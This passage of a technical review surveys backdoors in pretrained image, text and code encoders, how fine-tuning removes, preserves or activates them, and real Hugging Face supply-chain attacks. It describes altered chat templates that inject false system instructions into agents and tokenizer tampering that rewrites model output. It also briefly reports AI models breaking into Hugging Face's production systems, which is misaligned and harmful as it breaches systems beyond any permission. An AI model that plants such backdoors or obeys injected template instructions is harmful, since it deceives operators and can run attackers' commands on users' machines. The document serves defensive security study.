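| Backdoored US detector | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored detector, trigger signal amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored detector, trigger signal amplified 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The trigger lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the backdoored Swedish detector and by 2.5 points in the clean one, where the drop may have occurred because the trigger covered part of the sign. The backdoor had therefore survived, but the backdoored detector still recognised most triggered signs. Some neurons in the last convolutional layer responded only to the trigger, and still did after retraining. But the new layers were not trained on triggered images, so they had not learned to connect those neurons with a wrong answer.

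Amplifying the signal from these neurons made the attack stronger, and the 25% drop in accuracy in the paper's abstract comes from amplifying it 20 times. At that level, the detector was also 4.4 points less accurate on clean images than the one without the backdoor, which an operator might notice. BadEncoder largely avoids this problem by giving triggered images the embedding of a real class, which an accurate head will recognise without the attacker's help.

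Some attacks work only if the operator leaves part of the encoder unchanged. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yao and colleagues' attack on transfer learning succeeded 99% of the time when the operator froze the early layers and never when the operator retrained every layer. The position of the backdoor may matter too. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) argues that fine-tuning erases backdoors in a model's higher layers but has little effect on those in the first layers. Fine-tuning only the last few layers of an encoder is therefore unlikely to give much protection.

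### Retraining the whole encoder

BadVision, the attack that makes an assistant describe a different picture, survived a moderate amount of fine-tuning. Liu and Zhang trained their altered CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean photographs for three epochs (passes through the data). The attack's average success rate fell from 100% to 94.17%, and the similarity between triggered images and the target fell from 0.85 to 0.79. They do not report the learning rate for this test, which sets the size of each training step, so it is hard to judge how far the weights moved.

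Kurita and colleagues had found that backdoors were even more persistent in BERT, a text encoder from Google. Their triggers were rare strings such as "cf", and they measured how often adding one made a classifier label a negative film review as positive. They fine-tuned all of BERT's weights for three epochs with a learning rate of 0.00002, a setting they took from BERT's developers. When the attacker had the operator's own dataset, the trigger worked every time. When the attacker had only a similar dataset, such as reviews from another website, their method succeeded at least 99.8% of the time.

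The simplest version of the attack, which only trains the model on triggered examples, was less reliable. It succeeded just 14.5% of the time when the attacker used IMDb film reviews. Spam detection was harder to attack, and no version that kept the classifier accurate succeeded more than 58% of the time. Kurita and colleagues suspect that a trigger has trouble outweighing the obvious signs of spam, such as repeated get-rich-quick offers.

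Later attackers designed backdoors to survive fine-tuning. In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning easily erases earlier backdoors, and they present TransTroj, an attack that survives it. They tested TransTroj on three image encoders and six tasks, fine-tuning the whole model for 20 epochs each time. The learning rate was 0.0001 for two of the encoders and 0.00001 for the third, a vision transformer. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded on 91% to 100% of triggered images, and accuracy on ordinary images was usually within a percentage point of a clean model's.

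An attacker using TransTroj needs only about ten pictures of the target class and 10,000 or more unlabelled images, and can work without the operator's data. But the operator's task has to include the target class, so the attacker still has to guess what the encoder will be used for.

Encoders for program code, such as CodeBERT, also seem vulnerable. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!*, a 2026 paper from the software engineering conference ICSE, tested an attack on three pretrained models and three programming tasks. After the models were fine-tuned on clean data, the attack succeeded 91.62% of the time on average, and ordinary performance was 1.26% lower. The attacker only has to release the altered encoder and needs no access to operators' fine-tuning data.

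### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

Training changes a weight only if the change would improve the model's answers on the training data. If the operator's data never contains the trigger, the backdoor produces no wrong answers for training to correct.

Kurita and colleagues put this into a formula. Let L_F be the operator's training loss, which is high when the model makes mistakes on clean data. Let L_P be the backdoor's loss, which is high when triggered inputs fail to get the attacker's answer. Each has a gradient, written ∇, which gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase that loss fastest. After one small step of fine-tuning with learning rate η, the backdoor's loss changes by approximately

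ΔL_P ≈ −η ∇L_P · ∇L_F.

Suppose a model has two weights, the backdoor depends only on the second, and the gradient of the backdoor's loss is ∇L_P = (0, 3). If the fine-tuning loss on clean data depends only on the first weight, with gradient ∇L_F = (2, 0), the dot product of the two gradients is zero and the backdoor is unchanged. If the fine-tuning loss also depends on the second weight and ∇L_F = (2, −1), the dot product is −3. One training step with a learning rate of 0.01 then raises the backdoor's loss by 0.03, which weakens the backdoor slightly. If ∇L_F = (2, 1), the same step lowers the backdoor's loss by 0.03, so the operator's own training strengthens the backdoor.

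Rare words come close to the first case. BERT stores a separate vector for each entry in its vocabulary, so the vector for "cf" hardly changes if "cf" rarely appears in the operator's text. The neurons in BadNets that respond only to the trigger are similar. If a neuron's output is zero for every clean image, clean images produce no gradient for the weights into or out of it.

Kumar and colleagues' theory of feature distortion relies on the fact that fine-tuning leaves an encoder's features for unfamiliar inputs largely unchanged. This also makes fine-tuning less likely to remove a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the fine-tuning data.

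Wang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that a model is likely to forget a trigger that never appears in the operator's data. The formula allows for both outcomes. Clean data neither directly corrects the backdoor nor maintains it, but an image encoder uses many of the same weights for the trigger and for ordinary pictures. Thousands of training steps that improve its response to ordinary pictures can therefore disrupt its response to the trigger by accident.

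TransTroj makes such an accident less likely by starting with a trigger that already resembles the target class to a clean encoder. If the target is "dog", the trigger relies on features that the encoder uses to recognise dogs, and fine-tuning on the operator's dog pictures helps to preserve those features. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that changes no pixel by more than 10 of 255 brightness levels. When Wang and colleagues lowered the limit towards 3, the attack became much less successful because such a faint pattern could no longer resemble the target.

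### Backdoors that fine-tuning removed

Fine-tuning has removed or greatly weakened many backdoors. The table gives success rates before and after training on clean data, except in the last row, which compares two points in the same training run.

| Backdoor | Tested by | Clean training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets in CLIP | Li and colleagues | Adapters, 16 images per class of everyday objects | 91.2% | 4.5% |
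| BadNets in CLIP | Li and colleagues | Adapters, 16 images per class of scenes | 97.9% | 63.6% |
| BadCLIP in CLIP | Li and colleagues | Adapters, 16 images per class of scenes | 99.9% | 74.2% |
| FAB in a ResNet-50 | Jin and colleagues | Whole model, satellite images | 97.3% | 22.4% |
| NeuBA in a ResNet-50 | Jin and colleagues | Whole model, satellite images | 97.8% | 7.5% |
| NeuBA | Wang and colleagues | Whole model, everyday objects, second to twelfth epoch | 97.3% | 46.3% |

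The NeuBA backdoor, which ties triggers to embeddings that the attacker chooses in advance, seems to have disappeared completely in Jin and colleagues' tests. They counted any wrong answer as a success for NeuBA, so even a clean classifier would show some successes. In one test, on aerial photographs, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 got 12.7% of triggered images wrong and 12.3% of ordinary ones.

The tests on CLIP are relevant to more operators because they used low-rank adapters and very little data. The default settings were 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0002. The same kind of backdoor nearly vanished on one dataset and kept almost two thirds of its strength on another, so an operator could not have predicted the result. Adapters also leave the published weights unchanged, so any other product that uses the encoder without them still has the backdoor at full strength.

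Wang and colleagues also tested BadEncoder, fine-tuning the whole model for 20 epochs. The attack then succeeded less than 10% of the time in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, and between 27% and 81% of the time in the other five. The rates were highest on a set of pet photographs. This is some of the best evidence for fine-tuning as a defence, since nearly every classifier that Jia and colleagues built on a frozen encoder with the BadEncoder backdoor had been vulnerable. But the main comparison includes success rates only after fine-tuning, so some of these backdoors may have been weak to begin with, as Liu and Zhang found with BadEncoder in LLaVA's encoder.

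The operator's fine-tuning settings affect whether a backdoor survives. Kurita and colleagues raised the learning rate for BERT from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and reduced the batch size from 32 to 8. Their strongest attack on film reviews then succeeded 63% of the time instead of 100%, or between 50% and 56% if the attacker had only a similar dataset. Most of the drop came from the learning rate. Raising it alone cut the attack's success rate to 65%, while reducing the batch size alone left it at 99.7%. The researchers suggest that operators could protect themselves by using a learning rate just below the point where training becomes unstable.

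Raising the learning rate is not a reliable defence, and it lowered a clean model's accuracy by two points. On a second task, detecting offensive posts, the strongest attack still worked every time when the attacker had the operator's dataset and at least 82% of the time without it. For spam detection, the operator could not raise the learning rate because training failed above 0.00002.

Operators also have good reason to avoid aggressive fine-tuning, since it can distort the features they downloaded the encoder for. Kumar and colleagues' most accurate method trains the head first and then the whole model, and it changed the embeddings far less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Because it preserves good features, it might preserve a backdoor too. None of the persistence studies described here tested this method, although it is the kind a careful operator would choose.

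### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

In two recent attacks, the attacker releases an encoder that does not respond to the trigger, and the operator's own fine-tuning activates the backdoor. In terms of the formula, the attacker chooses starting weights from which the steps that reduce the operator's loss also reduce the backdoor's loss.

To prepare a Dormant Backdoor, the attacker repeatedly simulates a short run of fine-tuning on public images and adjusts the starting weights with three aims. Before the simulated fine-tuning, the model should give nearly the same answers as a clean copy. Afterward, it should give triggered images the attacker's label and ordinary images the correct one.

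Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs to prepare the attack on CLIP, then fine-tuned the model with adapters on five other datasets, covering objects, pets, flowers, food and scenes. The trigger worked on 0.1% to 0.6% of images before fine-tuning and on 99.2% to 99.7% afterwards. Accuracy on ordinary images was at most 1.8 points below that of a clean model.

The attack is described as needing no knowledge of the operator's task, but the attacker must still pick a target class. In the experiments, this was the first class of each dataset. An attacker who knew nothing about the task might choose a class it does not contain.

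Li and colleagues also varied the training method, and the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time in every case, including 96.5% with full fine-tuning. The 96.5% figure seems to come from an easier setting, in which the attacker had half the classes of the operator's dataset and the operator trained on the other half. The default result in the same comparison exactly matches the result for that setting. The figure is therefore weaker evidence about an operator who trains the whole encoder on data the attacker has never seen.

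Jin and colleagues designed Poison-then-Hide for full fine-tuning. The attacker trains the encoder on the backdoor and on the operator's kind of task at the same time, then suppresses the response to the trigger before release. In a test with a ResNet-50 and satellite images, the trigger worked on 0.01% of images when the encoder was released and on 87% after clean fine-tuning. The attack generally succeeded more often after fine-tuning when the encoder had learned the ordinary task well during the attacker's training. Jin and colleagues think this is because the backdoor then shares features with the task, so the operator's training is less likely to overwrite them.

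The attacker in this case needs to know much more: it must anticipate the kind of task and the target class, and collect a small dataset to match. The attack still worked when the attacker prepared the backdoor with one collection of aerial photographs and the operator fine-tuned on another. Counting only images whose label the trigger changed to the target, Jin and colleagues measured a success rate of 87% with the ResNet-50 and 49% with CLIP.

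In one test, the attacker prepared the backdoor with photographs of house numbers. The strict success rate was 45% when the operator also fine-tuned on house numbers, but 0.04% when the operator fine-tuned on handwritten digits, although both tasks have the same ten classes.

Operators cannot rely on finding such a backdoor by testing the encoder before adaptation. DECREE, the quick scan for small triggers, flagged none of the Poison-then-Hide encoders before or after fine-tuning. Repairing the encoder first didn't reliably help either. The distillation method MIMIC lowered the attack's success rate to below 4%, but further training on clean data raised it again to between 7% and 47%. One specialised detector, CLIP-Inspector, flagged all five CLIP models and reduced the attack's success rate to about 2%, but it works only on CLIP.

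### A test that neither side has run

Most of the evidence for persistence comes from researchers who were presenting a new attack and chose the test conditions themselves. Much of the evidence for removal comes from the same papers, which use older attacks as baselines. Attacks have therefore tended to survive fine-tuning when their own developers tested them and to fail when others did. There are exceptions. When Li and colleagues used BadCLIP as a baseline, it still succeeded on 74% to 98% of triggered images after fine-tuning, depending on the dataset, so persistence can't be dismissed as a product of favourable testing.

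The results for NeuBA show how much findings can vary between research teams. Wang and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both found that fine-tuning nearly eliminates it from ResNet encoders. On vision transformers, Wang and colleagues found that it still worked on 56% to 82% of images, while Jin and colleagues found that the trigger had almost no effect. The disagreement might be due to the teams' different pretrained weights and tasks, or to Wang and colleagues' extension of NeuBA to tasks with many classes. No one has directly compared the two newest attacks. Jin and colleagues tested four earlier attacks that depend on fine-tuning, but not Dormant Backdoor.

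An independent team could settle much of this by testing all the main attacks under the same conditions. It would have to use the settings that operators use, including frozen encoders, the default adapters in popular tools, full fine-tuning at several learning rates, and training the head first. With eight attacks, three widely used encoders, five training methods and five repetitions of each, the study would need 24 altered encoders and 600 fine-tuning runs, plus 75 runs on clean encoders to measure how often the trigger produces the target label by chance. The project would be substantial, but a university laboratory could do it because the encoders have only a few hundred million weights.

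The attackers should not know the operators' datasets or settings, and the testers should measure the backdoor before fine-tuning, at intervals during it and at the end. They should also report accuracy on ordinary images, because fine-tuning that removes a backdoor but ruins the encoder is not useful. If every attack's success rate fell to the level measured on clean encoders under some setting that preserved accuracy, operators would have a good reason to fine-tune their encoders. Fine-tuning could not replace checking where an encoder came from if even one attack survived all such settings without knowledge of the operator's task.

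## What operators check and what attackers have tampered with

Researchers studying the attack made every backdoored encoder described so far. Sceptics expect such backdoors to remain mostly confined to research. Criminals want passwords and money, and they can get both by copying a well-known model's name or adding malicious code to the script that loads it. A backdoor in an encoder takes more skill, and it is useful to an attacker only if an operator adopts the encoder and the attacker can later feed an image containing the trigger to the finished product. If the sceptics are right, operators should check names, code and small text files before weights.

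### The case for scepticism

The sceptics' best numbers come from a survey in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023). The paper asked 271 people who work on AI in industry how much access outsiders had to their data and models, and compared the answers with what published attacks assume. It concluded that researchers often assume more access than attackers have in practice. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, but only 6.6% of participants said that outsiders had access to theirs. An attacker also has to submit an input containing the trigger, and outsiders could both access the training data and submit inputs in only 4.7% of cases.

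Attackers may also avoid backdoors because simpler attacks take less effort. Grosse and colleagues expect attackers to use a method only if the benefit outweighs the effort and expense, and they cite an earlier observation that "attackers don't compute gradients". BadEncoder and BadVision both require computing gradients, which a criminal has little reason to learn if a fake download page is enough to steal passwords.

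However, the 4.7% figure is weak evidence about encoders, because it describes tampering with the operator's own training data, which BadEncoder and BadVision do not require. In the same survey, 48.1% of participants said they fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used none. Grosse and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromises a third-party model does not need to alter the training data.

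The survey does not report how many of the companies that fine-tune third-party models also accept inputs from outsiders, but 39.5% of all participants said outsiders could query their model. If the two answers were unrelated, about 19% of participants (0.481 × 0.395) would be in both groups, four times the 4.7%. Most of them would still be safe unless they happened to choose the attacker's model. The 4.7% is also only about 13 people, who answered in the spring and summer of 2023.

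### What operators check

*BadNets* (Gu et al., 2017) examined how people obtained pretrained models. The most popular source at the time was the Caffe Model Zoo, which listed 39 models, some with a hash of the weight file. The published hash for one model, Network in Network, did not match the file people were downloading. The model's page had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Another 22 pages gave no hash.

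The mismatch was probably innocent. Gu and colleagues guessed that the author had updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash. But the Zoo's download script compared hashes automatically, so anyone who used it for this model should have seen an error. Either people downloaded the file by hand, or they saw the error and did not mention it on the page. They would have had no more warning if somebody had replaced the file with a backdoored one.

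The comments on one model are weak evidence about operators in general, and Hugging Face has since become the largest source of models. In October 2026, Nguyen, Le and Babar published a much larger study, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*. They took 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe and searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for each model's exact name. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in a total of 5,040 code repositories.

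The most referenced model was one that Hugging Face provides for testing software. The second was a sentiment classifier that appeared in 449 repositories, although Protect AI had flagged its pickle file because the file could run code on the user's computer.

To find out how programmers used the flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files, and analysed them in four steps:

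1. They replaced the name of the flagged model with a marker, so that every file contained the same starting point.
2. They converted each file into a graph. The nodes are elements of the program, such as function calls and conditions, and the edges show how data and control pass between them.
3. They kept the part of each graph connected to the marker, which shows what the program does with the model.
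4. They searched these smaller graphs for the 50 most frequent patterns in each software framework.

The search produced 809 patterns, or 195 after removing those contained in larger ones. In the simplest patterns, the program passes the model's name straight to a function that downloads or loads the model. In others, the name first goes through a variable or one of the program's own functions. Some programs load the model only under certain conditions, which concern practical matters such as whether a copy is already on the disk. None of the patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin.

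The programs also made little use of the protections in loading software. Nguyen and colleagues found 533 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that could let its file run unwanted code. In 272 of them, the loading function had no safeguard. In the other 261, it had one, but the programmer had omitted it or switched it off.

These results probably make operators look more careless than they are. Everyone in the sample had used a flagged model, and operators who check models before using them would be less likely to choose one. Public code on GitHub also includes coursework and experiments, and a company may check its models on an internal server before any of its programs load them. The search for frequent patterns can miss a check that only a few programs make. It would also have missed pinned revisions, because these appear in the loading call as text values, and the researchers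 removed ordinary text values from the graphs before searching.

Most of the flags concern files that could run unwanted code, rather than models trained to misbehave. In the detailed sample of 289 models, 237 had flags for unsafe loading, 59 had flags for unsafe operations while running, and none had a flag for a backdoor; some models had more than one flag. The absence of backdoor flags is weak evidence that encoders have no backdoors, because that category covers hidden changes to a model's structure, like those Briglia and colleagues made, and BadEncoder changes only the weights.

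Still, if checking hashes were routine, at least one of the 195 patterns would probably have included it. Tools for installing ordinary software packages can record each package's hash and reject any other version. Hugging Face recommends pinning a model's revision and reviewing the code, but Nguyen and colleagues note that its software requires neither.

### False names and malicious code

Attackers have exploited this lack of checking with fairly simple methods. In May 2026, someone using the account Open-OSS uploaded an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the page copied OpenAI's description and told users to run a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. It reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with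 about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours.

The number of victims was probably much smaller than the download count. HiddenLayer, which discovered the false repository, considered the count "almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. The attacker had not altered anything OpenAI had published, so a user could have avoided the imitation just by noticing that the account was not OpenAI's. HiddenLayer found similar loading scripts in six more repositories, several named after popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

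Some attackers use the hosting site without offering a model. In late November 2026, the security company JFrog found at least 3,501 Hugging Face pages that advertised tools such as online game cheats and led visitors to password-stealing software elsewhere. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the same attackers created at least 201 model repositories, some empty.

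Attackers have also put malicious code inside weight files, usually in the pickle format. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a scanner that ran for more than three months at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It examined over 705,000 models from Hugging Face and found 91 malicious models, about one in 7,700. Some could give an attacker control of the user's computer or steal passwords from the browser. The scanner also found nine malicious scripts for loading datasets.

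In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two more models with malicious code on Hugging Face, whose scanner had missed them. They had apparently been on the site for more than eight months. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) says the models looked like tests of a new attack method and may have come from researchers rather than criminals, though the code would have given an outsider access to the user's computer. Hugging Face removed the models and improved its scanner.

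Attackers have also tampered with the software that loads models. Nguyen and colleagues mention an attack on Ultralytics, a library for detecting objects in images, in which someone altered the files that download and load models so that they also ran cryptocurrency-mining software. An operator could have downloaded a genuine, correctly signed model and still run the attacker's code.

In July 2026, the security company Zafran published three serious flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image generators that is downloaded about seven million times a month. Diffusers is meant to block custom code from a model's repository unless the user allows it, but the flaws let a maliciously prepared repository run its code anyway. Hugging Face had released a corrected version on 1 May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* does not mention any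 attack that used the flaws, so they show only that tampering was possible. An operator who relies on refusing custom code also has to keep the library up to date.

Earlier in July, AI models from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face's production systems. An intruder there might be able to alter files under their real names, which would be harder for operators to notice than a fake repository. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the intrusion used the systems that process datasets, but does not say whether anyone altered a hosted model.

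An operator who recorded an encoder's hash before the breach can download the same revision again and compare the hashes. A signature the publisher made before the breach would also work, but a hash displayed on the hosting site would not. After the breach, Crystal Morin, a strategist at the security company Sysdig, advised organisations to back up their model weights as carefully as their databases. A backup from before July would also serve as a reference copy.

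### Altered chat templates

Attackers have now used chat templates too. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026. The scan found five malicious models from two attackers, all of them GGUF language models with altered chat templates.

Two of the model files also had a malicious Windows program attached at the end, in a part that loading software does not read. The attacker uploaded these files first and changed their templates days later. The new template instructed the model to start every answer with a command, and a user who ran that command would start the hidden program. The Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) points out that chatting with the model did not infect the computer.

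The other three targeted AI agents, which can run commands on a user's computer. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. These models had a true backdoor, but the attacker had written it into a text template instead of training it into the weights.

Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 655,000. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a Hong Kong news article, that the five had 2,428 downloads by 27 November and 2,807 when Hugging Face removed them two days later. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and the first two models harmed only users who ran the command, so "victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong. The one-in-655,000 rate cannot be compared with the 2024 rate because the two scans looked for different things and the later one counted only models that were still online.

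黃 and Düzgün disagree about how the first attack began. 黃 writes that the files were clean at first, while Düzgün says they contained the malicious program from the start and only the template changed later. If Düzgün is right, an operator who had pinned the first revision would have avoided the malicious template but still had the hidden program on disk.

These cases support the sceptics' view of which components attackers choose. They also show that an attack can go from a research demonstration to real use fairly quickly. Düzgün credits the security company Pillar Security with showing in July 2025, about 16 months before the scan, that a GGUF template could contain hidden instructions. However, anyone with a text editor can alter a template, while an encoder backdoor requires training, so the same delay may not apply to encoders.

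An operator can catch such changes by reading the template or comparing it with the original publisher's version. Düzgün also released a free tool, gguf-radar, that looks for suspicious templates and hidden data without running the model. Switching to safetensors would solve only part of the problem. Its loader rejects files with extra data at the end, but the chat template is in a separate file that an attacker can alter just as easily.

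### Altered tokenizers

The evidence on altered tokenizers still comes from laboratory experiments. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) describes experiments at HiddenLayer on Microsoft's language model Phi-4. Changing one entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary could redirect web addresses in the model's output, replace a harmless command with a destructive one, or add a command that the model had not produced. The model predicted the same token numbers as before, but the tokenizer converted one of them into different text.

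Fine-tuning would not remove the alteration to the tokenizer, because it does not rebuild the vocabulary. NVIDIA observes that developers often retrain models without changing the tokenizer. A tokenizer is therefore much like a frozen encoder, but far easier to inspect, because it is a text file, and comparing it with a trusted copy would show which entry had changed.

NVIDIA adds that an attacker needs permission to change the file. Republishers always have that permission for their own copies. Divyanshu writes that operators do not usually verify the tokenizer, and Holmes (2026), in *Tampered Tokenizers*, says that as of May 2026 no public scanner checked for this kind of tampering. Both work for companies that sell security services, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, but their claims fit the lack of hash checks in the code that Nguyen and colleagues studied.

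Image encoders have no tokenizer. The risk applies to the language model in an assistant and to text encoders such as CLIP's.

### Why an encoder backdoor could go unnoticed

None of these incidents involved a backdoor in an encoder's weights. The Help Net Security article *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* likewise reports that researchers have no record of BADBONE, an attack on prompt learning, in deployed systems. The sceptics are right about these public reports, but how much the reports prove depends on how likely anyone would be to notice a backdoored encoder.

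If n malicious models are in circulation and each is discovered independently with probability d, the chance that none is found is (1 − d)ⁿ. For malicious code, d may be fairly high, because scanners look for it and people notice when their accounts are robbed. To use invented figures, if d is 50% and there are ten such models, the chance that none is found is about 0.1%. If d is only 1% for backdoored encoders, the chance for ten of them is about 90%. A lack of reports can therefore be strong evidence that malicious code is rare but very weak evidence that backdoored encoders are.

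d is probably low for encoders. Zhao and colleagues looked for malicious code, and Düzgün looked for suspicious templates and attached programs. An encoder altered with BadEncoder contains none of these, and in safetensors format it would pass as an especially safe download. Operators might not notice the attack during use either, because a classifier that misreads one sign bearing the trigger seems to have made an ordinary mistake.

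The sceptics' stronger argument, which does not depend on detection, is that a thief who can install malware using just a false name has little reason to take the trouble of tampering with an encoder. But this applies only to people who want passwords or money quickly. Someone who wanted a content filter to accept certain images, or an identity check to accept a certain face, could gain much more from a backdoor and would have good reason to keep it secret. BadVision showed that the training need not be expensive.

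A laboratory could give operators a better idea of the risk by scanning the few hundred most downloaded encoders with DECREE and publishing the results. If it found nothing, operators could be more confident that backdoors with small, visible triggers are rare, but they couldn't conclude the same about faint or dormant ones.

Until someone does such a survey, operators have better evidence about the other components than about encoder weights. For each part of a model, the table shows who tends to check it, which checks would reveal tampering, and whether the incidents above include a real case of it.

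| Component | Who checks it | What would reveal tampering | Real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository name and account | Operators, by eye | Comparing the account with the publisher's website; requiring the publisher's signature | Yes: the false OpenAI repository |
| Loading scripts and model code | Operators who read them before running them | A signed manifest that covers all files | Yes: malicious loading scripts. Backdoors in model code are known only from the laboratory |
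| Loading library | Its developers and outside security researchers | Comparing the installed files with an official release | Yes: Ultralytics. No reported attack used the Diffusers flaws |
| Code or programs hidden in a weight file | Hugging Face and security companies, with scanners | A malware scan; a hash from a trusted source | Yes: pickle files and two of the five GGUF models |
| Encoder weights | Very few operators; researchers who develop detectors | Comparison with a clean reference copy; DECREE, for some backdoors | None |
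| Connector and language-model weights | Very few operators | Comparison with a clean reference copy; a signed manifest | None |
| Tokenizer | Very few operators | Comparison with the publisher's file; a signed manifest that covers it | None: laboratory demonstrations only |
| Chat template | Operators who open it; users of gguf-radar | Reading it; comparison with the publisher's version | Yes: all five GGUF models |
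| Preprocessing settings | Operators who open the file | Comparison with the publisher's file | None |
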